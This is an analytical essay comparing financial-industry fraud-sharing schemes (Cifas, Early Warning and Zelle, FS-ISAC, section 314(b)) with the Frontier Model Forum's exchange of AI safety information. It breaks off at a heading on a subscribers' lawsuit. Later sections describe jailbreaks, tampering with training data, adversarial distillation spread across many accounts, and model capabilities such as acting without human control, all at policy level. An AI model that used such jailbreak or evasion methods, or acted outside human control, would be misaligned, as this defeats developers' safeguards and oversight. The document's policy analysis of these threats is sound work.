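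But a compulsory search is much simpler, because the bank just compares a list of names with its records and reports any match. A duty to volunteer suspicions would be harder to enforce, since a supervisor cannot easily see which suspicions a bank kept to itself. Banks that feared punishment for silence might also send warnings about harmless customers. Supervisors could also add pressure to share without a new law. McDermott noted that it is unclear whether bank examiners will now expect firms to use section 314(b) against fraud.

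The safe harbour has probably increased sharing in the US, because some of the exchanges behind those 65,480 reports would have been too risky without it. Nobody measured sharing before 2002, so the size of the increase is unknown. Many reports concern a single customer at a single branch and don't need to involve another bank. But if even one in ten of the 4.8 million reports in 2025 would have benefited from another firm's information, at most about 14% of those drew on section 314(b) sharing, more than two decades after it began. The UK has published no comparable figures.

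## Fraud and threat databases that have lasted: Cifas, Early Warning Services and FS-ISAC

Members of Cifas, a British fraud database, may search one another's cases only if they file their own, a condition that section 314(b) in the US lacks. Early Warning Services, owned by seven large US banks, applies much the same rule to its pool of account data. Both have lasted for decades. But the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), through which financial firms warn one another of cyber attacks, has run mainly on membership fees since 1999, so a contribution rule can't be the only reason such pools survive.

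### Cifas and its filing rule

According to Wikipedia, Cifas dates from 1988 and is a not-for-profit association with members from the public, private and voluntary sectors. Its members fund it. Suppose a man applies to one member for a car loan, using forged payslips. The lender spots the forgery, refuses the loan and files a case in the National Fraud Database. When he applies to another member for a credit card a week later, that member searches the database and finds the case before lending him anything.

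Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set four conditions for filing. The member must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime. Its evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous, and the conduct must fit one of the defined case types. Normally the member must also have refused or ended the product because of the fraud. This discourages careless filing, since a member can't usually list someone and go on earning money from them. A member must file everyone involved who meets the standard. Cifas runs a separate service for weaker intelligence, but a member with enough evidence for a full case must file one rather than send a tip there.

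Cifas's early figures show how a shared database gains value as it grows. According to CIFAS (2009), it had 74 members in 1991 and 273 in 2008. The number of address records they filed rose from about 11,000 to 571,000, while matches rose from about 9,400 to 9 million. That is less than one match per record filed in 1991 and about 16 in 2008. Some of the increase must come from older records still in the database and from people applying for more credit, but each new member also adds records and searches everyone else's.

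Members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, and prevented £2.4 billion in losses, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). They filed another 220,000 in the first half of 2026. The £2.4 billion is the members' own figure, as Rowe notes in *Fraud figures*. It works out at about £5,400 per case, which is plausible for a refused loan or card, but nobody can observe what a refused applicant would have stolen.

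### Early Warning and the bounced cheque

Early Warning began in the 1990s because a bank that accepted a cheque drawn on another bank didn't know whether the account was open and in good order. It could make the customer wait for the money, or pay out at once and risk the cheque bouncing. *Consortium Data Sharing* (Mortensen, 2023), a report that Early Warning commissioned, describes how banks solved this by pooling data on the status of their accounts and answering one another's queries.

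About 3,500 banks, government bodies and payment companies now use Early Warning's network. Contributors to its database work on a "give-to-get" basis, meaning that a bank supplies the kinds of data needed for the products it uses. Early Warning monitors the quality of this data. Some businesses get access through their banks. BMO's *Account Validation Service Description*, for example, describes a service that lets companies check who owns an account.

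Early Warning earns money from its services, with revenue of about $429 million in 2022, including about $200 million from its payment network, Zelle, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024).

Mortensen gives Early Warning's own example results for banks of three sizes. The last column divides the savings by the number of queries.

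| Bank's assets | Use | Queries | Alerts | Potential loss avoided | Per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50–100 billion | Checking deposits | 5 million | 16,000 | $4 million | $0.80 |
| $200–300 billion | Checking deposits | 10 million | 28,000 | $10 million | $1.00 |
| Over $300 billion | Scoring new accounts | 2 million | 39,000 | $39 million | $19.50 |

These are potential savings, and the company that sells the product calculated them. In the first row, the alerts covered $42 million of deposits, so Early Warning expected the bank to avoid losing only about a tenth of that amount. The pool seems to be most valuable when a bank is deciding whether to take on a customer, which is also when Cifas members search.

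### FS-ISAC and the shared attacker

The financial sector set up FS-ISAC in response to a 1998 US presidential directive that called on government and industry to share information about threats to critical infrastructure, according to American Banker's *ClearPoint Metrics Earns FS-ISAC Affiliate Membership*. The ISAO Standards Organization describes FS-ISAC as a non-profit funded by its member firms. FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* reports more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries. The ISAO listing is older and gives nearly 7,000, so either firms have left or FS-ISAC has changed how it counts them.

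FS-ISAC members exchange details of attacks, such as the internet addresses that hackers use, which the organization sends out through automated feeds. It also holds regional threat calls twice a month, and some benefits depend on the membership tier. One member recounted learning of a data breach at an outside company through FS-ISAC and acting before news sites reported it. FS-ISAC has no estimate of savings like Cifas's, and a prevented break-in is harder to put a monetary value on than a refused loan. Its *Supply Chain and Ransomware Threats Drove 60% Increase in Global Cyber Intelligence* reports a 60% rise in sharing, but that figure measures activity and gives little indication of its value.

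FS-ISAC invites members to contribute, but they mainly buy access with their fees.

### The contribution game

Suppose ten firms each hold one record of a fraudster. A firm that shares its record loses 3 units of value in staff time and legal risk, and each of the other nine firms gains 1. If all ten share, each firm gains 9 and loses 3, for a net gain of 6.

If firms can read the shared records without contributing, a firm that withholds its own record still gains 9 from reading the other nine. Sharing lowers a firm's payoff by 3 whatever the others do, so no firm shares and each gets 0 instead of 6.

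Now suppose only contributors get access. A firm that withholds its record while the others share gets 0 instead of 6, so all ten share.

| Firms sharing | Gain of each sharer | Gain of each other firm, free access | Gain of each other firm, contributors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | – | – |

The table also shows a weakness of the contribution rule. A firm that shares alone loses 3, so no firm wants to join first. Firms are better off inside the pool only if at least five join together. Founders can solve this by signing up as a group, and a pool that has survived its first years rarely faces the problem again, but a new pool with the same rule could still fail.

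FS-ISAC works without requiring members to contribute, partly because sharing has few drawbacks. An attacker's internet address reveals nothing about the firm's customers, and a bank under attack may want to ask others whether they have seen the same thing. If the advice it gets back is worth more to it than the trouble of sharing, a firm will share even when everyone else can read for free. FS-ISAC also collects information from security companies and government agencies, so members get something for their fees even if most of them contribute nothing.

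### What breaks the pool

Real firms differ in size. Suppose one of the ten is a large bank with four records, which would cost it 12 to share. It would receive only 9 from the others, so it stays out, and each of the other nine loses four useful records. If each of the nine paid the large bank 1 to join, it would end up 6 ahead, and each of them would still gain 3 from having it in the pool. Early Warning's ownership may work this way, since the large banks that hold many of the accounts own the company and smaller institutions pay it. The problem is also milder than the example suggests, because a large bank screens more applicants and so gets more use out of each record.

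Some records embarrass the firm that shares them. Suppose a firm also knows of a fraud by one of its own employees, and that sharing this record would do 10 units of damage to its reputation. Its harmless record already gives it access to the pool, so it has no reason to share this one. If the pool required both, the firm would lose 13 and gain 9, so it would leave. Cifas does require members of its Insider Threat Database to file every staff case that meets the standard of proof. But it opened its first staff database only in 2007, 19 years after Cifas began, and no operator can easily detect a case that a member chose not to file.

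Firms can cheat by filing low-quality entries, which cost less than good ones. Suppose a careless entry costs 1 to file instead of 3 and is worth nothing to anyone. The firm that files it still gets the other nine records, so it gains 8 instead of 6. If all ten firms do this, each pays 1 for a useless pool. The operator can prevent this by checking entries and cutting off the firms it catches. In this example, a firm gains less by filing carelessly than carefully once the operator catches more than two in nine bad entries, so the operator doesn't need to check every entry. Cifas's members must be able to produce the evidence behind each case, and Early Warning tests the data it receives.

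### Who loses the money

Cooperation in the game depends on a record being worth something to the firm that reads it. A lender loses £5,000 when a borrower disappears with it, but a bank loses nothing when a gang passes £5,000 of drug money through an account, and may earn a fee. Other people bear the harm, and the bank is fined only if a supervisor finds its controls poor. Fines can be very large, as ING's was, but supervisors impose them for years of weak controls, so a rival's warning about one customer hardly changes the bank's risk of being fined.

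Suppose a warning about a launderer is worth 0.3 to each bank that reads it, while sharing still costs 3. Even if all ten banks contribute, each receives only 2.7 from the other nine. Limiting access to contributors no longer helps, because access is worth less than sharing costs. The warnings may still be worth a great deal to the public, which is a reason for a regulator to run the platform itself, as MAS does with COSMIC.

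This explanation fits what Cifas's members choose to share. In 2008, 34% of their cases were identity fraud, 27% application fraud, 18% misuse of an account or other product and 9% account takeover, all of which can cost a member money directly. The explanation also fits the modest use of section 314(b) for suspicions of laundering. But laundering is harder to prove than a forged payslip, and secrecy rules limit what banks can say about it, so they might share less about it even if they bore the full harm.

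### Zelle: the same company, a different loser

Early Warning is a better comparison because it runs both a database of losses that banks bear and a payment network on which customers bear many of the losses. It launched that network, Zelle, in 2017 to compete with payment apps such as Venmo. Customers of more than 2,200 banks and credit unions use Zelle to send money almost instantly to an email address or phone number, and the banks treat the payments as irrevocable.

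A fraudster using Zelle could move an email address from an account at one bank to an account at another, so a fraud report that the first bank did not share did not protect customers of the second. In December 2024 the CFPB sued Early Warning, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, alleging that the three banks had failed to restrict customers who used Zelle to defraud others, or had not told Early Warning and the other banks about them.

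The CFPB also alleged that Zelle's original rules required banks to report payments customers had not authorised, but not "induced fraud", in which a customer is tricked into paying. It said many banks repeatedly failed to report even the fraud the rules covered, and that Early Warning let them report long after the event. Customers of the three banks had complained of more than $870 million in losses. The banks usually refunded nothing when a customer had been tricked, although since mid-2023 the network has required refunds for a limited category of impostor scams. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that three banks reimbursed 62% of consumers who disputed Zelle payments as fraud in 2019, but only 38% in 2023.

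If the allegations are true, banks pooled data for decades on bad cheques, which cost them money, but not on scams that cost their customers money. There are more innocent explanations. Banks were in a hurry to launch Zelle, and a scam is harder to define than a bounced cheque, because a customer who is unhappy with a purchase may also call it fraud.

The defendants denied wrongdoing. JPMorgan Chase accused the CFPB of pursuing a political agenda. Early Warning called the suit meritless, and Bank of America said that more than 99.95% of Zelle transactions go through without incident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo, Chase, Bank of America sued over alleged unchecked fraud* (2024). Even at that rate, up to about 850,000 of the roughly 1.7 billion payments Zelle carried in the first half of 2024 could have had problems.

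The CFPB dropped its case in March 2025, after the change of administration and before any court had ruled on its claims, and cannot bring it again. In August 2025, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued only Early Warning on many of the same facts. She alleged that consumers lost more than $1 billion between 2019 and 2022, and that Early Warning waited until 2023 to adopt basic safeguards it had proposed four years earlier. According to Payments Dive, the company called the suit a copycat and said James's office had not investigated Zelle.

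A federal judge sent the case back to state court in February 2026 (Hill, *NY AG's Zelle Fraud Suit Sent Back To State Court*, 2026). The American Bankers Association then urged the state court to dismiss it (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit*, 2026). On 20 July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond let nearly all of it proceed, so both sides can now demand evidence from each other. At this stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, and did not find that Early Warning broke the law (Consumer Finance Monitor, *New York court refuses to dismiss Attorney General's sweeping fraud case*, 2026).

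Early Warning had argued that it could not be liable for merely failing to act. Perry-Bond noted that Zelle conceded it still collects and keeps fees on fraudulent payments. A spokesman said the company would appeal and that fraud reports had always been "exceptionally low", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026).

### Britain splits the loss

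Since 7 October 2024, British regulators have required banks to refund most people who are tricked into sending money through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Previously, many refunds depended on a voluntary code, and the receiving bank, which held the fraudster's account, usually paid little.

Suppose a victim loses £10,000 to an account that belongs to a money mule. The sending and receiving banks now each pay £5,000. A warning about that account, which used to be worth little to the receiving bank, could now save it £5,000. Both banks also benefit from acting quickly. If a phone call freezes £6,000 before the mule withdraws it, each saves £3,000.

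In the game, the refund rules raise the value of a record without reducing the burden of sharing it. If access is free, a bank still gains nothing by sharing, however much its rivals would gain. So the rules probably encourage banks to read warnings, and to contact each other about a particular payment, more than to warn the whole industry.

The Home Office's anecdotal feedback on the 2023 Act, that direct sharing has increased but indirect sharing is still low, is consistent with that. But the government published its guidance on the Act in the same month that the refund rules began, so either could have caused the increase in direct sharing. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports a significant rise in cases involving mules in the first half of 2026. Receiving banks may be looking harder for mules now that they have to pay towards refunds,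 or there may be more mules.

Expecting a refund may also make some customers less careful and lead others to invent a scam. Zelle called the New York suit an attempt to give criminals "a blueprint for guaranteed payouts". The UK rules allow a bank to refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, and generally to withhold up to £100 from a refund. These limits give customers some reason to be careful, but they require banks to judge who was careless.

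### People on the wrong list

A strict filing rule creates more records, and some of them will be wrong. Many Cifas records concern victims rather than suspects. Nearly 130,000 of the cases in the first half of 2026 were identity fraud, where the name on the application usually belongs to the victim. Cifas tells members to record innocent people for their own protection and to distinguish them clearly from suspects. If members wrongly accused someone in one in a hundred of the remaining 90,000 or so cases, that would be about 900 people in six months, and each could have trouble with every member that searches the database.

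Cifas' *Information for consumers* states that a member that finds a matching record must investigate further rather than simply reject the application or close the account. But as with COSMIC's warnings, turning the person away is often cheaper than investigating.

US law treats Early Warning as a consumer reporting company, like a credit bureau. According to the CFPB's *Early Warning Services LLC* page, people may dispute a record with Early Warning and with the bank that supplied it. To do that, they have to know what the record is. Top Class Actions describes a suit that Shabani Stewart filed against Early Warning in March 2018, after several banks refused to open an account for her. Stewart alleged that when people asked for their files, the company did not properly disclose fraud alerts about them. One group in the class action consisted of people whose files reflected a fraud record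 without using the word "fraud".

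## The Frontier Model Forum: safety information exchange among AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which compete to build the most capable AI models, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. They set up the non-profit to create trusted ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined later, and these six were still the only members when Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, addressed a US House subcommittee in June 2026. He also said the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to exchange safety information, which is the Forum's closest equivalent to the banks' warning schemes.

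Financial firms readily shared warnings that saved the recipients money or embarrassed nobody, but shared less when other people bore the loss or the news reflected badly on the sender. This record suggests that AI developers in the Forum will readily warn one another about attackers they have in common, but will seldom report that their own models have failed or can do something dangerous.

### Three categories and nine uses

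Before the information-sharing agreement was signed, the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what members could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, open only to members, and limited to three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
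|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction | Jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to do what its developer has blocked), tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting without human control |

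Some of these categories expose the sender more than others. A threat report describes an outsider's behaviour. A vulnerability report may also reveal a flaw in the sender's own product, and a capability report shows rivals what the sender has built.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all concerned with safety and security. They include detecting threats, training a model to close a known safety gap, designing evaluations, and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

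Suppose developer A finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. It sends the prompt to the other members, and the Forum tries to get it to the teams that build safeguards. Developer B tries the prompt on its own model, finds that it works, and trains the model to refuse. All of this is allowed, but B may not use the prompt in a sales pitch to A's customers, much as a US bank may not use a section 314(b) letter to offer the suspect a cheaper loan. But if A also explains its fix, and B's researchers reuse the idea to improve a product, nobody outside B is likely to notice.

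The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It has published few other details, so outsiders don't know whether its staff read what members share, whether a member can send something to only some of the others, or what happens to a member that leaks information. The Forum also hasn't announced any rule like Cifas's, which requires members to contribute in order to read what others share.

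### What the members say they have shared

Members gave up very little in the Forum's early briefings, which it described when it announced the agreement. The briefings covered jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on people who misused its models. The Forum's role was to make sure the right researchers at the other companies heard about them.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the covered information, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity questions that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May it said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

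The Forum has not published how many items the six companies have exchanged, and the available descriptions don't indicate whether the number is closer to ten or ten thousand. FinCEN and Cifas at least publish yearly figures, which show whether firms are using their schemes more.

### Cooperation against model copying

The best-documented use of the exchange concerns adversarial distillation, which costs the members money. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but an outsider can do it to someone else's model by sending it a huge number of questions and recording the answers. US developers call this adversarial when it happens on an industrial scale and breaks their terms of service.

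By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Sharing would help developers catch a copier that spreads its questions among them. For example, a copier that wants three million answers could open 1,000 accounts at each of three developers and send 1,000 questions from every account. Each account would look like an ordinary business customer. If one developer noticed that 50 of its accounts used the same payment card and shared the card details, the other two could search their own accounts for that card. The furniture importer spread its activity across four banks in the same way, and the same remedy should work here.

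Meserole emphasised the danger to the public. A student model acquires many of the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards, and if its makers release it openly, anyone can misuse it. These concerns are real, but developers also have a commercial one, because a cheap copy takes customers from the original. A warning about a copier is therefore worth money to the company that receives it, like a Cifas record of forged payslips. Sharing the warning also doesn't embarrass the developer whose model was copied, since companies only copy good models.

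Cooperation on adversarial distillation seems to have come quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published accounts of it in February 2026, and they were reportedly working together by early April. The Forum's general agreement came 20 months after its launch, though the work on it presumably sped up the later cooperation.

Copying is also hard to fit within the agreement's limits. The agreement permits members to share information for safety, but the Forum has not explained how they separate that purpose from the commercial one of stopping a rival. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and said guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

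### Two companies and a weakness in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, with help from unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which cover encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

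The joint statement came at the end of a confusing week. On Monday, Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption built for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. The joint statement described the other weaknesses as unrelated to that work. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, called for faster upgrades, citing discoveries disclosed by leading AI companies, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Eight large technology companies backed the call. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply over the same days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) described the Saturday statements from the companies and the government as a coordinated effort to avoid more mixed messages.

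The joint statement is weaker evidence than it seems against the prediction that developers keep news of capabilities of concern to themselves. A model that can help break encryption has such a capability by the Forum's definition, but the flaws are in mathematics that other people designed, and finding them makes the companies' models look impressive. The NSA had also told the public that AI companies had made such discoveries before the joint statement came out.

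The statement also contains little about sharing between rivals. The companies did not mention the Forum or say when each learned of the other's findings. If the first company had promptly shared its discovery through the Forum, the second would have known about it before, or soon after, making its own. But a company might reasonably tell only the government about a weakness this serious, because each extra recipient raises the risk of a leak. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long either waited before telling anyone.

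### Developers outside the exchange

Several leading developers do not belong to the Forum, including xAI (part of Elon Musk's SpaceX), Nvidia (a chipmaker that also releases AI models) and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. xAI and Nvidia are still willing to make some commitments with Forum members. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that both signed voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026 alongside four members, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

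The gap matters because a group that all six members have banned can open an account with a developer outside the Forum. Even if every developer joined, the group could still download an openly released model and run it on its own computers, where no company can ban it.

In February 2026 the Forum said it would run a trial of voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it said it was still working on the trial. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three updates since the exchange began, the latest from May 2026, and none mentions a new participant by name. Chinese developers would be especially hard to include, since the exchange reportedly helps members detect copying by Chinese competitors.

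The founders wanted a channel for companies, governments and other interested parties. More than three years later, the Forum has described an exchange among only its six members, well short of the announced scope. But the founders set no deadline, and the Forum calls the present arrangement a first step. COSMIC has also grown slowly, but its owner has announced a rough timetable for expanding it.

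### The government's plan for an AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a wider channel, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), which would be the same kind of body as FS-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such centre organised around a technology rather than an industry. AI companies would probably use it to share information about threats with each other and with the government, which could then warn businesses and the operators of essential services. The Forum's exchange doesn't reach those operators, who include many of the most likely victims of AI-assisted attacks.

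The plan has moved slowly. In February 2026, when the Forum's exchange was almost a year old, a draft memo was passing between government departments, according to Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that he knew of no completion date. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later feel they needed to create a separate group.

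The administration has since set up other bodies with overlapping tasks. In July 2026 it formed a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI has found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A White House task force on AI followed. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that public discussions of the task force had left out CISA, whose official had been describing the AI-ISAC's progress. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Later that month, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). As of early December, the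 government does not appear to have opened the AI-ISAC or set an opening date.

Legal protection for sharing is also becoming less certain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats, was close to expiring in November. The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council through which infrastructure companies and officials can talk, but the new version lacks the liability protections of the old one, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The US experience with section 314(b) suggests that legal protection alone produces only modest sharing, but the Dutch case shows that a scheme without a secure legal basis is vulnerable.

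Some of the existing bodies doubt that a new centre is needed. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating institutions from scratch. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information-technology industry's sharing centre, IT-ISAC, makes a similar argument. The Forum and IT-ISAC both run channels that a new centre might duplicate, so they have a stake in whether one is created. The experience of rival KYC utilities, which split the same customers between them, gives their argument some support. However, the Forum's exchange covers six developers, and the industry centres mostly serve the companies that attackers target, so somebody still has to pass warnings between the two groups.

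### Testing the prediction

The first part of the prediction holds up fairly well. The exchange on copying, the briefings on OpenAI's threat reports and the shared collections of jailbreaks all concern outsiders who can harm several members. Jailbreaks expose a weakness in the sender's model, but a technique that works on everyone's models doesn't embarrass any one company in particular. Observers can't check how readily members share, because everything the Forum has published would be consistent with a company passing on only one warning in twenty.

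The second part of the prediction is harder to test. The agreement covers dangerous abilities, and the Forum says members have shared the information it covers. The Forum's February update names vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols among the things shared, and gives no example of a dangerous ability. That fits the prediction, but a discreet organisation would leave out such an example even if members had shared that information.

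A hypothetical example shows why a company might hold back a safety warning. Suppose writing up a warning costs a member $20,000 in staff time and saves each of the other five members $50,000. If all six share one warning a month, each spends $20,000 and gains $250,000 a month. Now suppose one member's warning is about a serious failure of its own model, and a leak would cost it $50 million in lost business. With a 1% chance of a leak, the expected damage is $500,000, so sharing costs the member more than it gains even if everyone else shares in return. The member comes out ahead only if the chance of a leak is below about 0.46%, the point at which the expected damage equals its $230,000 net gain from sharing.

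Better confidentiality lowers the risk of leaks, which helps explain the Forum's long legal preparation. But even if nothing leaked, members would still be tempted to share harmless cases and withhold embarrassing ones, as Cifas's members are with staff fraud.

The prediction also does not account for the fact that an AI developer can gain from announcing a dangerous ability, whereas a bank gains nothing by admitting that it served a launderer. Anthropic's published report on its Mythos Preview model, which Meserole cited, showed that the model completed every task in a widely used hacking test. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer such abilities to selected defenders, who use them to find and fix software flaws. Developers may therefore announce abilities that impress customers quickly, and through public channels instead of the Forum. The prediction probably holds better for unimpressive news,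 such as a safeguard that failed for a month or a dangerous answer that reached a user before anyone noticed. There is almost no public evidence about how often members share such failures.

### Secrecy and its costs

The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust, which companies lose quickly if they fear penalties, lawsuits or giving a rival an advantage. It therefore started with a few companies and a narrow list of subjects. Singapore's government gave much the same reason for starting COSMIC with six banks. The Forum also warns that some of what members share is too sensitive to publish, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers.

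Critics object that the exchange is voluntary, has no outside auditor, and is run by the companies whose behaviour it concerns. In its assessment of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said that details of how the agreement works and how members use it were unclear (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The Forum has since clarified the permitted uses, but not how much members use the exchange.

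Member control is not a serious flaw by itself. Cifas is also a members' association, but it publishes its figures and requires evidence for each case. The need for secrecy explains why the Forum withholds jailbreaks, but not why it withholds totals. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing that members shared, say, 140 vulnerabilities and three capabilities of concern last year. With only six members, a small number might start rumours about which company had made the reports, but the Forum could avoid that by publishing yearly totals or ranges.

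The lack of figures matters more because of what the Forum recommends to lawmakers. It argues that formal reporting duties should cover clearly defined incidents, and that voluntary channels generally suit near-misses and early warning signs better. It also doesn't want sharing a warning to accidentally trigger a duty to report, as a section 314(b) letter can for the bank that receives it. This is a reasonable concern, because companies would share less if every message could start an official inquiry. But near-misses at its own laboratory are among the things a company has least reason to volunteer, and the Forum is asking governments to rely on a channel whose use they can't measure.

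Some of the Forum's members are now accepting outside checks elsewhere. The Straits Times reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a self-regulatory body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokers police their own industry, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The six companies that signed the White House commitments have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Amazon and Microsoft, the other two Forum members, are not among the six. If the auditors' work extended to the exchange, they could compare a company's internal list of serious failures with what it had sent to the Forum,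 and publish only the proportion it had shared.

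## Competition law when AI developers agree on safety

The Frontier Model Forum has asked the US government for clearer guidance on what competition law allows its members to share. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and asked the government to waive the law for certain safety conversations between rival AI companies. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued four of those companies, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

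### What rivals may not agree on

The main rule on agreements in US competition law, known as antitrust law, is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. It bans separate firms from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm acting alone can't break it, so section 1 wouldn't stop Anthropic from deciding by itself to hold back a model for six months. If Anthropic and Google made that decision together, section 1 would apply, even if they wrote nothing down.

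Courts condemn some agreements whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. People who make these agreements can go to prison. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

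Safety is hard to use as a defence under this rule. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that defendants may show that their agreement improves competition, but may not argue that competition itself is dangerous.

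### An attack report, a common test and a pause

Suppose developer A discovers a group using 50 accounts to extract instructions for making a nerve agent, and sends the group's prompts and payment-card details to developers B and C. A court would have little to object to under competition law, because the report contains nothing about A's prices, costs or future products, each developer decides for itself whether to close an account, and the three compete as hard as before.

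The risk rises if A's message also reveals how much its customers spend, or if all three agree to refuse the same customer. A joint refusal can be an illegal boycott, especially when the customer is also a competitor, as a company that copies models usually is. Bank warning schemes such as COSMIC let each bank decide for itself what to do about the customer, and AI developers have good reason to decide separately too.

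Adopting a common test is a little riskier. If A, B and C use the same test of whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, buyers and regulators can compare the results. Courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason. But a standard can also keep rivals out. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a US fire-safety association with 230 new members, who voted to keep a competing plastic product out of the electrical code. The steel makers said the plastic was a fire hazard. The plastic product's manufacturer sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1988. An AI test that costs $5 million to run could shut out small developers, even if its designers did not intend that.

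An agreement to pause is much harder to defend. If A, B and C promise one another not to release a stronger model for six months, customers wait longer for better products than they would under competition. This is an agreement to limit output, which is close to what courts condemn without considering the reasons for it. A court might still apply the rule of reason because the situation is new, but the companies would then face the same problem as the engineers, since their main justification is that competition is dangerous.

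Governments have acted against companies that agreed to slow a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers who agreed to a pause would say their case is different because they were holding back a technology that threatens the public, while the carmakers held back one that protected it. They could also argue that customers want safe products. But antitrust courts look mainly at gains to customers in the affected market, and most of the people a pause would protect from a catastrophe are not customers.

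### The subscribers' lawsuit

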